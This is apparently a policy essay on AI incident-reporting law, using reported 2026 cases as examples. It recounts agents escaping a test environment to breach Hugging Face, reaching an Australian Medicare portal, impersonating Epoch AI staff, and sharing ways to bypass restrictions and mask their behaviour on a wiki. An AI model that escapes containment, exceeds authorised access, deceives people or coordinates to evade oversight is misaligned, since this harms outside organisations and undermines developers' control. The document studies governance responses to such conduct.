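The data protection laws in the third row can require a report before anyone proves harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, even if no customer has lost money, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

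After making any report the law requires, companies can share incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, so ignoring them could count against a company in court. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general incident response guide to cover AI, possibly with a section on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadline.

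### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet but was only partly isolated. OpenAI had no live monitoring good enough to alert staff when agents got out. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. The attack went undetected for more than a week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*.

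The agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Hardwareluxx reports that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that other customer models and datasets were unaffected. The harm was therefore mainly the intrusion and the work of investigating it.

On the day before the breach, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act required OpenAI to report a flaw in the isolation of a test environment, although SB 53 was in force and the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year. The Commission could not yet investigate or fine developers of these models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

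California's law still required no report after the breach. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that the breach did not meet the mandatory threshold. Because nobody had died or been injured, only the rule on deception could have applied. Breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception against the developer, and the state would also have needed evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk.

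An earlier event might fit the deception rule better than the breach of Hugging Face does. Reuters describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki from May 2026. Researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had used the site to share ways of bypassing the company's restrictions and masking their behaviour. Somebody would still have to decide whether these messages made a disaster with 50 casualties materially more likely.

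A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It is less clear whether OpenAI was obliged to do so. Fischer and Presta note that the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the breach, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

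### The EU inquiry

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and asked for more. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but Brussels still lacked an overall picture. Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

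In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found a breach of the Act or imposed a fine, but a lawyer quoted by The Next Web says that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can lead to a fine on its own.

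The Commission's legal position makes it hard to use the Act to prevent a first escape. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act began to cover OpenAI's model only when its safeguards failed, so it could not have required better safeguards beforehand.

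Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts accept it, developers would have to look for such hazards before a model escapes, and the duty to assess risk would matter more than the duty to report. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, so a court may well have to decide.

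### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI evidently had neither a working limit on which outside systems the agent could reach nor monitoring that would have revealed the access quickly. Neither Fischer and Presta nor TechRadar describes any theft of patients' records or any injury.

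OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days after it happened, by TechRadar's count. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

These two figures imply that the breach went unnoticed for about 54 days. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have brought the notice forward only to about day 57. The delay also put evidence at risk. A TechRadar article says that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, so an Australian agency with that policy would have had six days left before it began losing the relevant records.

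No AI law clearly required a report on the day before or the day after. SB 53 covered OpenAI, but the known facts don't meet its definition. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds personal information to report a breach that is likely to cause serious harm, but in this case that organisation was an agency that didn't know about the breach. The AI Act covers risks in the EU, so an intrusion in Australia would at most be evidence of how the same model might behave in Europe.

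### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data.

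Trajectory Labs had not asked for Epoch's consent and admits that it lacked extra protections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory also had a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. The agents returned to the live site even after the two organisations had agreed to use a local copy. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all such tests on 2 November.

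SB 53 requires developers to report, and Trajectory Labs was only testing a model. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch has not verified. Google might therefore have had to report if the agents had caused enough harm. The dispute over models in testing would matter less here, because GeekWeek dates Argon's release to 13 October, a week before the first event. But nobody suffered a listed harm, so no AI law clearly required anyone to report.

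The federal practices had come out four days before the agents first visited the site. Trajectory says it never told the agents to break in or impersonate people, so their behaviour probably counts as a control incident, or at least a near miss. Neely writes that no regulator required either organisation to publish its account, and argues that each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. That pressure works only when the victim notices the incident, as Epoch's staff did within hours.

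### Where harm thresholds fail

Gomez and colleagues developed an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and tried it on ten cases. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. One alert concerned a database left exposed on a platform for agents. The actual harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. A rule based only on actual harm would probably have missed it.

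The three discarded cases included an alleged plot to use ricin, which the researchers describe as a near miss. A step for near misses evidently doesn't guarantee that every alarming case is kept.

Their severity scale also had no way to combine scores from different categories. One case involved sexualised images made without people's consent, and another involved psychological harm to chatbot users. Each scored 3 in several categories but never 4. The two cases escalated only because the procedure groups events that share a cause.

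Most laws do not group events this way. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) similarly criticizes the Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents for assuming that one system causes one event. If 500 companies each lost $100,000 because their coding agents followed the same hidden instruction, the total would be $50 million, but each company might consider its own loss too small to report.

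A reporting threshold can be too high or too vague. California's $1 billion threshold is 50 times the estimated cost of the leak in the agent case. The AI Act sets no figure for "serious harm" to health or property, so a developer cannot easily test for it. Gomez and colleagues suggest the EU's rules for financial firms as a compromise. Those rules use several measurable criteria, including whether an incident affects more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches at least two member states. A leak of 200,000 customers' records would exceed the threshold for clients.

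For the most serious hazards, a list of reportable events may work better than a numerical rating. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues propose the same treatment for three kinds of AI event: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. They consider it justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. The theft of model weights illustrates the last condition, because the developer cannot see what the thief does with them.

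### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommended in a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara that mandatory reporting be extended to near misses and to events during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara notes that the public learned of recent escapes only through independent researchers and voluntary disclosures by AI firms, victims and government testers.

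Requiring reports before anyone is harmed mainly gives the regulator more time. Suppose one escape in 20 causes serious harm, independently of the others. On average, 19 escapes will come before the first that does. If the law requires a report only after serious harm, the regulator will learn of the problem from the twentieth escape on average, even though the earlier ones might have revealed the same broken safeguard.

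GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases. Voluntary access may not be enough for these. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open.

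Critics worry first about the number of reports. If each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged were a reportable near miss and took a minute to read, a regulator would need about 90 people working for a year to read one company's reports.

That is a reason to adopt a narrow definition more than a reason to reject mandatory reporting. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation handles around 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events that hurt nobody. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal notification of an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge. Escapes that reached an outsider would need a formal report, but blocked attempts of a familiar kind could go into such an exchange as monthly totals, which would also supply the attempt counts missing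 from most published records.

Self-incrimination is a harder problem. A company that reports a near miss gives regulators, and perhaps a future plaintiff, evidence of a weakness in its controls. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so the objection is mainly about how they will behave. The National Law Review advises companies to put incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. Reuters cites four people who said that some at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted wider scrutiny of agent activity. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation.

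GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. In American aviation, for example, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI version would need similar limits. It might protect a company that reports a missing sandbox soon after discovering it, but not one that knew about it for six months and reported it only when a journalist was about to publish the story.

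Near misses are also hard to define, which is why the OECD dropped its separate tier for them. Lawyers could easily disagree about what "reasonably foreseeable" means in the federal practices. In the agent case, one might call every session without a sandbox a near miss, while another might count only a failed attempt to wipe the database. It is easier to establish whether an agent crossed a boundary its operator had set, because an auditor can check that from logs without estimating what might have happened next.

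Companies could still evade a rule based on boundaries by setting none for their agents, so the rule would have to specify a minimum, such as no unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. They could also delay discovering events. If the deadline starts when staff learn of an event, a company with poor monitoring has fewer events to report and more time to report them, and the owner of the cluster might never have to report anything.

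GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, which would let an investigator reconstruct what the company should have noticed. Legislators could also count the reporting deadline from when a company with reasonable monitoring would have discovered the event. In the Medicare case, if such monitoring would have caught the access within a week, a 72-hour deadline would have required notice by day 10 instead of day 84.
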